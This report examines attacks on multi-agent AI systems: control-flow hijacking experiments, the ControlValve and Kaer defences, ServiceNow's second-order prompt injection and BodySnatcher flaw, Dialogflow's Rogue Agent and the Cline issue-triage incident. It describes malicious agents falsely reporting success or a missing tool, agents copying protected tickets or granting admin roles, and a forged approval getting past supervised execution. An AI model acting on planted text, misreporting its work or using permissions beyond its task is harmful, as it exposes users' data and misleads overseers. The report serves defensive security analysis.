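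Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, came closer to the original attack. They used the popular CrewAI framework to build a single web agent and a team of specialist agents with the same tools, then exposed both to the same hostile pages. In one scenario, a shopping site returned an error at checkout. The user had asked the system to look for help on online forums if anything went wrong, and a planted forum post offered a remedy that sent the user's login session to the attacker. In the team, a shopping agent met the error, a research agent found the post, and a file agent saved the session data and uploaded it. The context that would have identified the file as sensitive was lost before the upload request reached the file agent.

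| Model | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Each attack success rate covers 36 trials, some with extra safety instructions or a planning step. The team was more vulnerable on three models. It did not appear more vulnerable on GPT-5.2, but not because it noticed the attack. In most cases where the GPT teams failed to complete the attack, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, a mistake that would also spoil legitimate work. Safety instructions reduced the rate to zero for Sonnet 4.6 but barely helped the GPT-5.2 team.

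Mallick and colleagues report the most recent figures for Magentic-One. They gave an attacker full control of the agent that reads files and tested 14 goals, such as deleting data, running a planted script or ending the task early. Attacks succeeded in 65% of 820 trials on GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% on the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can only plant a file would presumably succeed less often, because the attacker in these trials added its instruction to every reply from the agent.

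### A separate weakness or a special case?

Control-flow hijacking can work even if the first agent is harmless and the wording changes on the way. Single-agent injection, by contrast, requires the agent that reads the planted text to misuse its own tools, and self-copying text requires each agent to reproduce it. Paraphrasing weakened the self-copying worms, but a paraphrased false report can still send the orchestrator to the wrong agent, and may look more trustworthy without its odd details.

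Trail of Bits nevertheless describes the attack as a variant of prompt injection aimed at control flow. There is a good case for that, since outside text still enters as data and ends up steering a model. The categories also overlap in practice. Malla and Siby list control-flow hijacking separately from the spread of a malicious prompt between agents, but assign their checkout attack to both.

Another experiment is harder to fit under the older heading, because the attack cannot work on a lone agent, which has no other agent to hand work to. One hostile site collected the role of the agent that visited it. A second site then used that role to persuade another agent to hand its work back to the first agent, which was still waiting for it. CrewAI could not resolve the circular handover, and the run crashed. This happened in 83% of trials on GPT-5.2, 69% on Sonnet 4.5 and 50% on GPT-5.4, but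 never on Sonnet 4.6, which usually flagged the request as suspicious. The crash is partly due to how CrewAI records unfinished handovers, so another framework might not crash.

Control-flow hijacking seems to be a special case of injection because of how it enters the system, but a separate weakness because of where it takes effect. Where it takes effect matters more to a tester. Someone who checked the help desk's three agents one at a time could pass all of them and miss the weakness, and a filter that looks for commands could miss a false statement of fact.

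### Fixing the permitted order in advance

Earlier defences relied on a model to judge whether a proposed step matched the user's intent, but this did not reliably stop the attack. Trail of Bits recommends that software outside the model validate the chain of commands before anything runs.

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman, Wagle and Shmatikov, 2025) proposes ControlValve, which restricts the calls an orchestrator can make to other agents. Before the agents start work, and so before they have read anything hostile, ControlValve uses the user's task to derive a grammar that specifies which agents may act and which may follow which. An LLM also writes rules for the instructions each agent may receive, covering matters such as where the data came from and whether the request suits the task. A call goes ahead only if it satisfies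 both the grammar and the rules. If a call is blocked, the orchestrator may try another agent, but only within the permitted order.

At the help desk, the grammar for a billing question might allow the reader to run first, then the planner, then the record-writer. The grammar would block a false report that called for an agent with access to software releases. But if a false report led the planner to send the record-writer to the wrong account, the sequence of agents would still be valid, and only the rules could stop it.

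Mallick and colleagues tested ControlValve, using its creators' code, alongside Magentic-One and Kaer, their own competing system. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed when no agent was malicious.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 65% / 91% | 52% / 79% | 50% / 84% |
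| ControlValve, permitted order only | 58% / 76% | 41% / 69% | 40% / 56% |
| ControlValve, order and rules | 30% / 54% | 20% / 34% | 21% / 54% |
| Kaer | 8% / 64% | 12% / 66% | 20% / 41% |

The permitted order alone lowered attack success by only 7 to 11 percentage points, presumably because many of the attacks used agents that the task already needed and changed only what those agents were told. On GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, a planted script that encrypted the user's files ran in 84% of trials with no defence, 64% with the permitted order and none once the rules applied.

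Neither part handles the omission of a necessary agent well. When the attacker labelled such an agent unreliable and asked the orchestrator to leave it out, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials against the full ControlValve on Sol, compared with 54% against undefended Magentic-One. ControlValve checks the calls an orchestrator makes, and a skipped agent produces no call to check.

### The price of a fixed plan

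ControlValve's protection came with a large drop in ordinary usefulness. On Sol, it completed 54% of tasks, compared with 91% for Magentic-One. It also did worse on tasks that did not need an unexpected agent. When the only obstacle was a faulty or limited tool, and the system had to retry a step or give it to another agent, ControlValve completed 48% of tasks and Magentic-One completed 96%.

Mallick and colleagues blame the rules for most of the damage. Their figures support this for the two GPT models but not for DeepSeek, whose completion rate fell from 84% to 56% with the permitted order alone and hardly changed when the rules were added.

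ControlValve would probably do better in everyday use than it did in these tests. Mallick and colleagues wanted to test replanning, so all 14 tasks contained an obstacle that the request did not mention. This puts a plan fixed beforehand at a disadvantage. A help desk that handles the same few kinds of ticket all day might lose much less, and a person could write its permitted orders.

The plan is hard to loosen for less predictable work. The designer could permit every agent that might be needed, but the grammar would then forbid very little. The system could instead write a new grammar whenever it got stuck, using what the agents had reported so far, but then a false report could influence the rules meant to limit its effects.

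### Restricting what a report can contain

Kaer lets the planner change the plan but restricts what the other agents can report to it. An agent that fails must choose its reason from a fixed list, such as a missing input or a refused permission. The agent's own words never reach the planner. The planner can repair the plan only through seven set operations, such as repeating a step, adding a step or assigning a step to another agent. Ordinary software then checks the new plan against the permissions for the task. CaMeL similarly keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

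Mallick and colleagues also ran a version of Kaer that differed only in letting agents explain their failures in free text. On Sol, attacks succeeded in 24% of trials with free text and 8% with the fixed list. This is the clearest evidence that coordination messages themselves carry the attack. The gap was smaller on DeepSeek, at 28% and 20%.

The fixed list blocks useful information as well as hostile information. An agent can report that it could not find a figure, but not that the figure is on a company's investor page. On both GPT models, Kaer reliably solved only eight of the 14 tasks, and most of the others needed such details. An agent can also lie while keeping to the list. The malicious agent sometimes got its work reassigned to the agent the attacker wanted by falsely reporting that it lacked a capability.

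Kaer had another blind spot because its planner read no results. When the malicious agent did nothing and reported success, the resulting error went unnoticed in 34% of trials on Sol. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads everything, caught it every time. Mallick and colleagues then added a model that reads each supposedly successful result and either accepts it or rejects it with a reason from the same fixed list. In trials where the malicious agent always reported success, this cut the attack success rate on both GPT models from about 13% to 3%, and the number of ordinary tasks completed changed little. The checking model can be misled by what it reads, but it can only pass the planner a reason that the malicious agent could have reported directly.

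## Low-privilege tickets and high-privilege agents in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's commercial software closely resembles the hypothetical help desk. Large organisations use it to handle IT tickets, personnel requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents, which some newer documentation calls Otto agents, can read tickets, change records and send email. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, showed that someone who could only file tickets could use these agents to obtain the contents of a ticket they had no permission to read. The attack relied on agents getting help from each other, as ServiceNow had designed them to do, and didn't need a false error report.

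### How the agents find each other

A feature called agent discovery lets Now Assist agents get help during a task from agents that nobody placed in the same workflow. ServiceNow's example of agents sharing a job is a password reset, in which one agent works out what the user wants, others verify the account and run a security check, and a fourth resets the password.

In ServiceNow, two components do the work that a single orchestrator does in other systems. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. The other component, which ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent when a task needs another one. According to AppOmni, most users and many administrators don't know that either component exists.

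The Orchestrator can find an agent only if the LLM in use supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and that agent is marked as discoverable. AppOmni found that a typical installation met all three conditions by default.

Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. AppOmni names ServiceNow's model as the default, while ServiceNow's reference documentation (2025) names OpenAI's, but both models supported discovery. Agents deployed to the same chat assistant automatically joined the same team, "often without users realizing it", and became discoverable when an administrator published them.

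ServiceNow's *Agentic conversations in Virtual Agent* (2025) tells administrators that they must manually enable agents to make them discoverable in Virtual Agent, the company's chat assistant. This seems to contradict the last point, but the two accounts are compatible if the manual step is publishing the agent. An administrator who does this probably thinks of it as letting employees talk to the agent, but the same step also makes the agent available to the other agents on that assistant.

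### From a new ticket to a protected one

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's prebuilt agents and allowed only an administrator to use them. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

This user filed a ticket and planted instructions in its description to copy the contents of a protected ticket into the user's own. The summarising agent that read the description had no tool for this, so the instructions had to make it pass the task to another agent. Planted text that gets one agent to hand harmful work to another is called a second-order prompt injection.

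The text had no effect until a request from the administrator led the summarising agent to read the ticket. The agent treated the copying as part of its task but could not do it itself, so the system brought in the record-management agent from the same team. That agent read the protected ticket and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could see them.

The platform's access rules had stopped the attacker from opening the protected ticket directly, but Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. The administrator was allowed to read one ticket and change the other, so the platform let the agents do both. It did not check what the author of the planted text was allowed to do, which makes this another case of the confused deputy.

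ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* explains that administrators can choose which user roles may access an agent. Costello had restricted access in this way, but the attacker never needed to contact an agent. The restriction may have made the attack more damaging, because these agents now always ran with an administrator's authority.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's demonstration. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) describes the company's current detector, Now Assist Guardian, which uses a small language model to detect injections, offensive content and sensitive topics. Injections are hard to detect at a help desk because tickets are supposed to contain requests and copying text between records is routine. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but AppOmni doesn't explain why the protection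 failed or report how often the attack succeeded.

ServiceNow's own researchers have also found such weaknesses. *Attack What Matters*, their paper on automated security testing, includes a case study of the version of Now Assist built for security teams. Their tool found injections that could manipulate the assistant's recommendations, including in cases involving phishing emails.

Costello reported two other attacks. In one test, an agent gave a malicious user the administrator role. In another, on an installation that could send email, agents sent information from records to an outside address. Gaining the administrator role is probably the most serious of the three attacks, because the attacker could then log in and use that role without an agent's help.

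### Intended behaviour and risky defaults

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello agreed that the AI had no bug, telling The Hacker News, a security news site, that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". So there was no faulty code to patch, unlike with BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), a separate flaw in ServiceNow's software.

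ServiceNow's position is reasonable, since an agent that works for an administrator needs some of the administrator's permissions, and customers already had settings that would have prevented the attack. But to use those settings, a customer had to know that publishing two agents to one assistant would let the agents call each other. AppOmni's objection to the defaults is strongest here, because a warning in the documentation helps only administrators who read it.

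AppOmni also sells AgentGuard, a product for monitoring agents that its article repeatedly promotes. Costello told The Hacker News that organisations that weren't closely examining their configurations were "likely already at risk". An attack needed an agent that read outsiders' text, a more powerful agent on the same team, tools that ran without approval, and a privileged user who started the process. That combination may well have been common, but neither AppOmni's article nor The Hacker News's gives data on how many customers were exposed. AppOmni's commercial interest is more reason to doubt its estimate of the danger than its account of the mechanism, which ServiceNow confirmed.

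ServiceNow's later *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) supports AppOmni on an important point, that an agent inherits all of a user's roles unless role masking limits which ones it can use. ServiceNow rates this as a medium security risk that could lead to privilege escalation and accidental exposure of data. Role masking is on by default but off if the setting is missing from an installation, so administrators have to check that it exists.

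Role masking would probably help most against the attack that assigned the administrator role, because an agent that edits tickets doesn't need to assign roles. It would help less against the copying, because that attack only read and updated tickets, which the record-management agent must do as part of its job. According to ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026), agents that employees use through the Otto panel still run their tools as the logged-in user.

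David C's rule would limit an agent to the permissions of anyone whose text it reads. This would have stopped the copying, because the ticket's author could not open the protected ticket. But people often file tickets to ask for something they can't do themselves, so the rule, if applied strictly, would leave the agents unable to resolve many legitimate requests without a person's help.

ServiceNow's other documented defaults are mixed.

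| Setting | Default | Consequence for planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Override that makes every tool run without approval | Off | Tools that need approval still need it |
| Sharing of short-term memory within a conversation | On | A summary of one job is available to the next |
| Memory of past interactions | On | Stored material can reach later conversations |
| Guardian's check on tools connected through MCP | Off | Guardian does not examine those tool runs |

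AppOmni did not test whether planted text could persist in either kind of memory. The experiments on self-copying text suggest that someone should.

### What the recommended settings would stop

AppOmni's main recommendation is supervised execution, in which a tool waits for the user's approval before it runs. It advises this for any tool that can read, create, update or delete records, or send email. In the demonstration, supervised execution would have let an administrator who had asked about one ticket refuse when an agent tried to open another.

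A supervised attack also succeeds if the user approves it, so AppOmni goes too far in stating that these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an administrator reviews 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The administrator would see a malicious action about once every 50 working days, among thousands of harmless ones, and by then may be approving requests out of habit. The malicious request would also look routine, because it would come from the company's own record-management agent and propose the kind of change that agent makes all day.

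Approval also takes time, and an agent that stops before every read may save its user little work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists friction for users among the drawbacks of securing agents. At a conference in autumn 2026, Paul Fipps, ServiceNow's president of global customer operations, said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells automated controls, but the problem is real. Approval probably works best for rare actions with obvious consequences, such as giving someone the administrator role. It is a weaker defence against an agent copying a paragraph from one ticket to another.

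According to AppOmni, if any of an agent's tools runs autonomously, switching on the autonomous override makes all of them do so, including those set to wait for approval. ServiceNow and AppOmni agree that the override is off by default, so the advice for most customers is to check that nobody has switched it on. Tools already set to run autonomously will do so even with the override off.

Separating agents into teams does not require anyone to monitor them. If the summarising agent and the record-management agent had been on different teams, the Orchestrator could not have connected them and this attack would have failed. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still use planted text to misuse whatever the agents within a team can do. At a help desk that may be a lot, since a team that resolves tickets needs one agent to read them and another to update them. The separation would protect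 more if the updating agent could change only certain fields in the ticket being handled.

Separating agents into teams also reduces the benefit of agent discovery, because an agent that meets an unexpected problem can get help only from the few agents chosen for its team. ControlValve's fixed order of agents had a similar drawback when tasks contained surprises, although teams restrict only which agents can take part, not the order in which they work.

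AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor agents, chiefly by comparing the original task with the tools they used. For example, a request to summarise a ticket should stand out if it ends with a change to a user's roles. But agent discovery is meant to bring in agents that nobody planned for, so some legitimate work will look odd too, and AppOmni publishes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for its product. Although an administrator who receives an alert can revoke a role, the alert is too late to stop an email that has already reached the attacker.

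Customers can do this without buying AppOmni's product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that ServiceNow's AI Control Tower logs what agents do and monitors whether the outcomes drift from what was intended.

### The agent that changed salaries

ServiceNow's staff had found a simpler problem in an internal security test in 2025, when they prompted an agent built for routine personnel requests and got it to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with *Analytics India Magazine*. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database. It wasn't supposed to use that function, but nothing outside the model prevented it.

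As Cross describes it, the test involved a single agent, so separate teams would have made no difference. Removing the function would have been enough, because no wording can make an agent write through a read-only connection. But least privilege cannot stop the misuse of a permission that an agent needs, so this remedy would not work for the record-management agent in Costello's demonstration, whose job is to change records.

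Casey recommends requiring a person's approval before high-risk actions, such as direct changes to a database, and giving every agent a named owner. Casey also recommends managing changes to an agent's configuration like changes to production software, with testing and formal approval. An agent that was safe when it could only look up leave balances may become unsafe when someone adds a tool, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

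### ServiceNow's controls in 2026

In May 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a kill switch on stage, using a simulated attack in which planted text had changed an agent's pricing rules. Fortune (2026) reported that a single button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had touched and opened a high-priority security incident. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, a setting with a similar name in ServiceNow's documentation instead detects agents that are triggered too often on the same record. By default it only sends a warning, and it isn't designed to detect planted instructions.

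In August, ServiceNow announced a product for controlling what agents from any platform can access, according to IDM's *AI Agents Get the Same Identity Governance as Staff*. By September, its managers were describing shutdown as the last of several steps. Bhakti Pitre, a vice president responsible for AI security products, said a kill switch "is not just a button", according to Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*. Pitre said an agent that stops producing results might need only a pause, but one that is allowed to give 10% discounts and gives 100% after a prompt injection should be shut down. ServiceNow can also identify which business processes depend on an agent, so that whoever stops it knows what else will stop.

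AI Passport, announced on 15 October, is meant to act before something goes wrong, whereas pausing an agent or shutting it down only limits the damage afterwards. It is a cryptographically signed credential that states an agent's identity, the actions it may take, the systems it may use and the person accountable for it. Software checks these limits as the agent works, including when it uses other companies' tools. "Without that baseline, every guardrail is just advisory," said Nenshad Bardoliwalla, ServiceNow's senior vice president of AI products, as quoted by Gillin (2026) in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*.

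In ServiceNow's demonstration, a customer service agent could issue refunds below $25 by itself, and its unrelated abilities were switched off. An $18 refund went through, but the system rejected a $40 request because it needed human review. Planted text could still cause the model to attempt the larger refund, but could not change the limit. The same kind of control would have stopped the salary change if the agent's credential had not allowed it to write to the pay database.

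However, a cap on each refund doesn't limit the total. Forty improper refunds of $24 would cost $960, so a company would also need to cap the number or combined value of refunds. Organisations can pause an agent, restrict it to approved tools or deactivate it when it exceeds its authority, but each of those $24 refunds would be within its authority.

Costello's copied ticket is harder to catch with a credential of this kind than an excessive refund, which can be spotted by its amount. The record-management agent read one ticket and updated another, which it may legitimately do many times a day. To block the copying, the software would also have to detect that the request came from a ticket written by someone who could not read the protected one. AI Passport, as announced, identifies the agent and its owner, but not who wrote the text the agent is acting on.

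## BodySnatcher and other flaws in the software that joins agents

About a month before AppOmni published the copied-ticket attack, Costello had reported a more direct way to control ServiceNow's agents. An attacker could pose as an administrator and give an agent orders without planting any text. The software that delivered the request attached the wrong person's name to it, but the model was not misled about what it was reading. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

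### An old chatbot with new callers

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chat assistant, is older than the Now Assist agents. In its original form, it matches a user's message to a topic, a scripted workflow for a job such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. It can do only what is in the script. Many organisations connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow.

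Each such connection has to establish whether a message comes from an approved outside program and which ServiceNow account belongs to the person writing. The program can prove it is approved by presenting a fixed credential, in effect a password. A feature called account linking matches the person to an account, and everything that follows runs with that account's permissions.

ServiceNow later added connections of this kind so that other companies' agents could reach its own through the A2A standard. According to AppOmni, the new connections had two faults. They used the same fixed credential for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer with active connections. They also linked a caller to an account using only an email address, without requiring a password or a second proof of identity such as a phone code.

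The two faults made each other worse. Together, they let an outsider who knew the credential pose as any user whose email address they knew, and work email addresses are rarely secret. A separate credential for each customer would have confined a leak at one company to that company, and requiring a second proof of identity to link accounts would have prevented anyone from impersonating a user with a stolen credential alone.

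### From a scripted chatbot to an agent

AppOmni nevertheless describes the risk from these two faults alone as "relatively minimal". An impostor talking to the scripted chatbot could only start workflows whose steps a developer had already fixed. The worst use AppOmni found was to have the chatbot send a human support worker what looked like a request from a trusted colleague. Replies went to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so any follow-up question from the support worker would have gone unanswered.

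The same false identity became dangerous when it reached an agent. ServiceNow's official interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account. The software then converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. Costello found that the older chatbot interface, which had no such login requirement, could start the same topic.

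Any active agent could run by this route if the user had permission to use it. A customer who had installed the software but never deployed an agent to a chat channel could therefore still be exposed. AppOmni says people generally believed that an agent could not run outside testing without such a deployment.

ServiceNow supplied several example agents with the software. One of them, a record-management agent like the one in the copied-ticket attack, could create records in any table of the database. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records. Costello used the agent to create an account and make it an administrator. Costello then set a password through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in, after which an attacker would no longer need the agent.

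The agent also made up for the attacker's inability to see replies. Giving the new account a role in the database requires the account's internal identifier, which does not exist until the account is created. An attacker using a conventional interface would have had to read that identifier from a reply, but the agent already had it from creating the account and used it to assign the role.

During the attack, the tool that created records ran under supervised execution, the setting AppOmni recommends as a defense against the copied-ticket attack. The agent therefore stopped before each change and asked for confirmation. Costello could not see the request but could predict it, and sent an approval under the same false identity. An approval step protects against impersonation only if the request reaches the real account holder by a route the impostor doesn't control, such as an app on the administrator's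 phone.

### The fix and its late publication

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts on 30 October and gave updates to customers who run the software themselves, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow replaced the credential and removed the example agent.

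The public catalogue entry did not appear until 12 January 2026, more than ten weeks after the fix. The technology news site The Stack reported that, until then, ServiceNow's notice was available only to customers. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave self-hosted customers time to update. That is a fair reason, since a public description could have helped attackers reach any customer who had not yet updated. But security teams that rely on the public catalogue could not learn about the flaw there during those ten weeks.

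The entry in MITRE's catalogue (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which used an older version of the scoring system. Both scores are high because an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, and a 14 January assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. GCVE's page gives a statistical forecast from November 2026 of a 53% chance of exploitation activity in the following 30 days, higher than for about 99% of scored flaws. This is consistent with the earlier statements, because the forecast is not a record of successful attacks and most installations have had the fix for a year. Self-hosted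 customers who have not updated still have good reason to do so.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", a ranking that is hard to check. It also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications. This shows that the software is widespread, but not how many of those companies had the faulty connections active.

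AppOmni is more convincing when it warns that ServiceNow responded with "point-in-time fixes". ServiceNow replaced a credential and deleted one agent, but a customer can still build an equally powerful agent and link accounts to it by email address. AppOmni advises customers to require a second proof of identity for account linking, and notes that changing the setting is not enough because the script that links accounts must also perform the check. It also recommends formally reviewing new agents before they go live and removing unused ones. ServiceNow's software flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

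### One edit permission at Google

In *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), the security firm Varonis described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer service chatbots and voice assistants. Unlike BodySnatcher, which an outsider could exploit, this flaw required a small amount of existing access. An attacker with permission to edit one agent could gain control of others in the same project, the unit into which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources.

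Developers can add their own code to a Dialogflow agent, for example to check what a customer has typed. Google ran this code for all of a project's agents in one shared environment, and Varonis found that code from one agent could alter the software that ran the code of all the others. This attack "did not touch the model at all" (The Hacker News, 2026), but it would have let an attacker read customers' conversations with any of those agents and make the agents send messages of the attacker's choosing, such as a request to log in again. To a customer, the message would have looked like the chatbot's own reply.

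The attack was hard to notice. After altering the shared software, the attacker could restore the original code in the agent's settings, so a developer checking the settings would see nothing wrong. Google's logs did not record the alteration. The shared environment could also connect freely to the internet, so data could bypass a barrier that Google sells to keep it inside a customer's protected services.

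The flaw affected only agents that used custom code, and only a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account could exploit it. This makes it narrower than some descriptions suggest. Even so, a company that let a contractor edit a chatbot for shop opening hours could have exposed the conversations of another chatbot that handled insurance claims.

Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis also knew of no exploitation, but says both companies recommend checking for suspicious edits made before the fix. That recommendation is compatible with Google's statement if Google meant that customers need do nothing to close the flaw. The edit that began an attack would have left a trace, but the logs missed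 the attack's central step, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than usual that no customer was compromised.

| | BodySnatcher | Rogue Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | The shared credential and an email address | Permission to edit one agent |
| What failed | Identification of the caller | Separation between agents |
| What the attacker could reach | Any account with a known email address, at any customer with the connections active | Every agent with custom code in one project |
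| Time from report to full fix | One week for most hosted customers | About seven months |

The repair times probably differed because ServiceNow could replace a credential and delete an agent, whereas Google presumably had to change how it ran its customers' code. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the work in June.

Rogue Agent has no number in the public catalogue, so a company that tracks flaws by number could miss it. An earlier Dialogflow flaw did get one, although Google had fixed it on its own servers too. According to *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, developers who could edit an agent's connections to outside services could gain privileges across the whole project. The security firm Tenable found a related problem in which Dialogflow ran some tools under a service identity with broad permissions, so a person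 allowed to edit an agent's tools could start other cloud programs without having permission to do so. This is nearly the original form of Hardy's confused deputy, and it works even if no model misreads anything.

### Ordinary faults with larger consequences

BodySnatcher would have worked even if ServiceNow had used a model that never followed planted instructions, because the request appeared to come from an administrator, who is entitled to create accounts. It would also have worked if an ordinary web form with the same powers had replaced the agent. The catalogue entry accordingly files the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that applies to any software. AppOmni also ranks it among AI vulnerabilities, but *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company framed the case as traditional authentication weaknesses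 that become more severe when connected to agents.

But such power was available behind a chatbot only because of the agent. A web form that could create any record in the database would have alarmed most reviewers. Companies want agents that can do tasks nobody wrote out in advance, so there is no complete list of what an impostor could make an agent do.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for software that uses LLMs and found no kind of coding weakness specific to such software. The most common problems were familiar ones, such as programs that let outsiders insert commands. Missing authentication was more prominent among the advisories that referred to LLMs.

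*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw in two and a half months. More than half concerned either the gateway that connects its components (121) or the links to messaging apps (119). Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, and one concerned communication between agents. The recurring fault in the messaging links was that OpenClaw decided whom to trust using sender identity details that could change on the messaging platform, which closely resembles the flaw in ServiceNow's account linking.

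These counts understate the dangers specific to models. An advisory usually describes a flaw that a programmer can fix, but a model's tendency to follow planted text cannot be fixed that way. AgentWorm exploited that tendency in OpenClaw in most of its trials, yet the corresponding category makes up 2.3% of the advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues treat manipulation of the model's input as a stage of attack that has no equivalent in older frameworks. They also say that few advisories concern communication between agents because it is new, not because it carries no risk.

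Product names can distort such counts in the other direction. ServiceNow now calls its whole product the AI Platform. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform Now Exploited* (2026) reported in July that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the platform that let outsiders run code. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) described four more flaws in August, three with the maximum severity score. A tally of "AI platform" vulnerabilities would include all of these, although running code without permission is an old problem in computer security.

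### Who should look for them

Finding BodySnatcher and Rogue Agent required examining credentials, permissions and the separation between programs, which is normal application security work. Testing agents by planting instructions in documents would have found neither flaw. Costello told The Stack that no AI tools had helped to find BodySnatcher.

A reviewer who examined only the chatbot connection might have underrated BodySnatcher, because the shared credential was a minor problem on its own, in AppOmni's judgment. The reviewer also has to find out which agents a caller can reach after passing the identity check, including agents that nobody has deployed, and what their tools can do. That changes whenever a team adds an agent or a tool, so existing connections need another review each time.

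*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) borrows its approach to isolation from operating systems, which have long kept one user's programs away from another's. Every agent program it tested had at least one severe flaw, such as letting one user read the logs of another's sessions. OpenClaw was vulnerable to every attack in the study, while IronClaw, which has fewer features and a more deliberate security design, was vulnerable to seven. In a supplementary experiment, the models carried out most of the attacks without objection, so a company should not rely on the model to refuse an attack that the surrounding software has failed to stop.

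Much of this work falls to the vendors, because customers often cannot do it. Costello told The Stack that customers' hands are mostly "quite tied" when a flaw lies in the vendor's software, and Google's customers could not inspect the environment that ran their own code. Customers can still keep a list of their agents, switch off the ones they don't need, and grant permission to edit an agent as cautiously as they would permission to run code. They also have to check any agents and connections they build themselves, which the vendor will not repair.

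*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies, treats AI security as part of general cybersecurity. If one team in a company builds agents and another manages accounts, someone therefore has to review the agents and the account system together. At ServiceNow, the account-linking fault looked minor without the agent, and the agent looked safe on the assumption that only real administrators could give it orders.

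## From a GitHub issue to a software release in the Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool, available as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program. Its developers work in public on GitHub, and on 21 December 2025 they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the reports, called issues, that users file there. Considered alone, this agent also looked fairly safe, because it could read the project's code and reply to issues but had no permission to change the code. Eight weeks later, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, and the most likely explanation begins with an issue that the agent read.

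### A hidden link to the release process

The agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Each new issue started a job that copied the issue's title directly into Claude's input. By default, the component Anthropic supplies for this purpose responds only to people who can already change the project. Cline had turned off that limit, which let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent, and had given the agent a command shell. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

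The shell ran on a temporary machine, and the job's permissions were narrow. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, wrote in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only directly accessible secret was Cline's key for using Claude. The greater danger came from the build cache, where jobs store files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. At that time, any job on the project's main branch could write to this cache, even if the job didn't need a cache. Another job built and published a test version of Cline every night, using third-party code loaded from the same cache. Someone who controlled the sorting job could put altered files there, and the nightly job would run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

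The two jobs exchanged no messages, and the nightly job didn't use a language model. The cache worked like memory shared between agents, except that it carried program files instead of notes. A reviewer who listed the sorting agent's inputs, tools and permissions would have had no obvious reason to look at the nightly job.

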